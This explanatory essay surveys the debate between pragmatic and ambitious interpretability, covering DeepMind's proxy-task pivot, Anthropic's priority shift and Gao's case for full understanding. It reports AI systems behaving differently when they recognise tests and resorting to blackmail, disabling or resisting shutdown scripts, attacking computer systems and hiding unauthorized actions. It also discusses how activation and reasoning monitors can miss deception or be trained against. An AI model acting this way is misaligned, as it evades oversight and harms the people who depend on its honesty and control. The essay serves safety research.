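In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and five colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. Their projects would now use proxy tasks, measurable problems in current models that resemble those researchers expect in more powerful ones.

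Their main example comes from Anthropic. In alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first showed no misaligned behavior at all, because it had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model ran:

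v = h(test) − h(real user), h′ = h − cv

Here c sets the strength of the change. With this "steering vector" subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in about 8% of cases. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the field's attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem. Dictionaries did no better than the difference between two prompts.

The example shows that researchers can expose a serious problem with very little understanding of the model, but it is weaker evidence of how large the problem is. Several other steering vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail, so the measured rate depends on which vector researchers choose. A vector could also cause bad behavior itself, although DeepMind's team doesn't think this one did.

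Some proxy tasks don't require looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown did, it always complied. Reading the reasoning and testing a clearer instruction was much quicker than tracing a circuit, but the explanation may not apply to other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

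Google DeepMind gives several reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far away:

- Models may spread features over several layers.
- Models increasingly write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so there is a much more complicated process to explain.
- Dictionaries leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away.
- Other components compensate when researchers remove one, which hides its role.
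- Models designed to be interpretable cost too much to compete with the most capable ones.

Most of this fits the evidence from GPT-2 small, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The growth of written reasoning is probably the most serious obstacle to behavioral coverage. A person would need five to ten working years to read the attribution graphs for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, at one graph per token.

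The objection about compute has weakened somewhat since 2025, because Yan and colleagues found a way to make an existing small model sparse with much less compute.

DeepMind's team suspects that a model's behavior comes partly from an understandable structure and partly from a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They are willing to explain the understandable part and either ignore the rest or limit its effects. Ignoring the rest makes sense if the goal is to learn why a model usually does something. Claiming that a model will never do something would also require limiting the effects of the messy rules, and researchers have made little progress on that.

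### Objections to working on proxy tasks

A proxy task can also mislead. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss a more careful liar. The team also cites a contest in which researchers had to find a goal that others had trained into a model. Contestants could succeed partly by searching the training data for suspicious documents. With a real hidden goal, the training data might contain no such documents.

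*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who judge interpretability by its results on practical tasks will keep any method that beats simpler ones, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the model. The warning is fair, but a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers can use their explanation of a behavior to predict which small change to a prompt will stop it, and a wrong explanation would probably give a wrong prediction.

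Another objection is that nobody can plan a major discovery around its uses. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replies that the great majority of progress comes from smaller steps. DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it. The team thinks too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it, but admits it is hard to tell how many are working on full reverse-engineering.

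### Why Nanda does not expect a guarantee

Nanda had already argued in May 2025, in a personal capacity, that interpretability would not provide a reliable test for deception. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he writes that it is difficult to prove a model has no deception circuits. He also doesn't expect current lines of research to produce a highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability.

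He recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defense. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail in the same cases. Suppose one monitor reads a model's outputs, another reads its activations, and each misses 10% of deceptive behavior. Together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they always miss the same cases.

An imperfect method can therefore be worth using if it catches what other methods miss. But even a 1% miss rate is far from the guarantee that Elhage and colleagues hoped for in 2022. Nanda gives up both that guarantee and the list of features that was supposed to support it.

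### Anthropic's 2027 target and its new priorities

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set a more optimistic target. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and hoped researchers would succeed before models became too powerful.

Like behavioral coverage, this target is a share, but of a model's problems instead of its prompts, so it matches neither of the two endpoints. Nobody has a list of those problems to use as the denominator. Anthropic could plant 100 flaws in test models and count how many its auditors find, but finding 90 wouldn't show that they would find 90% of the flaws that arise by accident. Researchers can also detect a problem without being able to explain it. DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, but the researchers still didn't know how the model represents it.

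On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work, by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has shifted substantially toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun to study how models think at other levels of abstraction.

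One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read a model's activations. Such monitors don't need a complete list of features, but researchers must check that they work on reasoning the model doesn't write out.

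Another reason is that Claude and other models have already misbehaved by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators need to find out why, and the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" or which part of its situation influenced it. They start with a known incident, so whether a method works on that case matters more than its success rate on random prompts. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, and it continues to study how models think and generalize.

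These are good reasons to work on practical problems first, but they don't show that the older goal was a mistake. Some people at Anthropic still pursue it in very small models. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson described the hope of reading a network like a computer program. They trained a one-layer transformer and broke it down into direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

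Turner and colleagues study a problem that would remain even with a perfect list of features. Some connections between features may exist only because the features share the residual stream, and these connections may do nothing useful or even make the model worse. The strange connections between game names and peptides in Anthropic's 18-layer model may be an example. Turner's team measures how much each connection affects the output and whether it helps the model's predictions. If researchers could reliably identify the unhelpful connections, they could remove them and interpret the rest.

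### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) appeared four days after DeepMind's announcement. Gao was giving a personal opinion, which OpenAI's interpretability team may not share.

Gao argues that two explanations of a model may predict the same behavior, especially if one explanation is that the model is scheming. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but a debugger shows what the program is doing and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao hopes mechanistic understanding will do the same for a model.

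Gao also expects future AI systems to differ a lot from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. Knowing only that a steering vector works on Sonnet 4.5 doesn't help with that prediction. This is a strong argument for understanding safety methods in depth, though it doesn't show that anyone has to understand the rest of the model.

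Gao proposes two kinds of test in response to the complaint that full understanding is too vague a goal. For features, researchers would write an explanation of when each one is active, predict its activations from that explanation, and replace the real activations in the model with the predicted ones. For circuits, they would use causal scrubbing or a stricter successor to show that a circuit is necessary and sufficient. In both cases, the model should perform as well as before.

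Existing methods are a long way from passing. Gao writes that the strongest available metrics give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". Such metrics can't show which method is closest to success, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Goodfire, for example, replaced only one neuron at a time when it tested its descriptions. The stronger metrics can still keep researchers from mistaking a high score on a weaker test for full understanding.

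Gao admits that full understanding "might not even be possible" but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. As evidence of progress, Gao points out that the attention heads in the indirect-object circuit contain 1,664 channels in total, while one of OpenAI's sparse models can perform a task of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The sparse models' circuits also pass a somewhat stricter test, in which researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training data instead of over similar sentences.

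The comparison favors the newer research because OpenAI trained its models to be readable, while Wang and colleagues had to explain a model that already existed. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the methods could be extended to existing models. The next milestone would be a readable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. Gao hopes that studying it would show researchers how to build a readable GPT-2, which would still be many generations behind current models.

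### Impossible, too slow or unnecessary

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes the clearest claim that fully understanding a model is impossible. The commenter argues that models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Looking up only the details needed for one question would not avoid the problem, because being sure of the answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes it, which again involves the whole model.

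This is convincing about what one person can know, but it doesn't show that a complete written explanation, checked mostly by computers, is impossible. Bushnaq and colleagues made an early attempt at such a check by searching for supposedly unimportant pieces that change a model's output. Current decompositions fail this check when the search runs long enough.

DeepMind's team is less pessimistic than the commenter, saying it can't rule out success with more time and investment. Wiblin is more pessimistic than the team. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, he calls the most ambitious version of the project "probably dead" because the technical and practical barriers are too great. The doubts about "true concepts" are narrower because they apply to the idea of a single correct list of features, not to explaining a large share of prompts.

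Researchers could also reach one endpoint without the other if their explanations were only local. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asked whether they might find a good explanation for every small region of a model's inputs but none that holds for all inputs. Behavioral coverage could then reach 100% without anyone having a general account of the model.

The complaint that full understanding takes too long is better supported. DeepMind's team wants its research to pay off within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five, in case powerful AI arrives soon. Lindsey's reasons also concern what Anthropic needs now. Slow progress on coverage also supports the complaint. Nobody has yet published a coverage estimate based on random prompts.

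But this is also the claim that new evidence could most easily overturn. Another commenter on Gao's post argues that a line of research is promising if it could produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labor. AI agents can already describe many components of small circuits, though they are less reliable on normally trained models. If the agents improved enough to explain a model's behavior on thousands of random prompts, teams would have much less reason to set coverage aside.

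Google DeepMind's team argues most clearly that full understanding is unnecessary, writing in a companion post that researchers can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding. The Sonnet 4.5 tests support this view for finding problems, but not for showing that a model has none, which was the purpose of enumerative safety. Nanda answers that no known method could show the absence of problems in a superintelligent system, and his view that full understanding is unnecessary depends partly on that claim.

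Partial methods may also stop working once developers rely on them. If a developer keeps changing a model until a monitor finds nothing wrong, the model may end up with problems the monitor can't detect. A commenter who supports Gao expects deeper understanding to be harder to evade, because developers could fix the cause of a problem instead of training against a warning signal. This is plausible, but nobody understands models deeply enough to test it.

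Researchers outside these teams see options beyond choosing one of the two approaches. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* replies to both Nanda and Gao, arguing that each side is right about something important and misses something else. Barez and colleagues, who work mainly at universities, describe six directions for the field: the pragmatic approach, the ambitious approach, studying how models learn, tracing the causes of models' behavior over time, having models interpret themselves, and automating the search for mechanisms. A researcher could combine several of these, for example by using automation to pursue full understanding.

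Barez and colleagues also list as open problems when mechanistic understanding is necessary and how well proxy tasks represent the real goal. Whether mechanistic understanding is necessary may depend on the safety claim. A developer who wants to know why a model attacked a computer system may need to understand only a few of the model's mechanisms, but one who claims that the model will never do so again needs some way to account for all the others.
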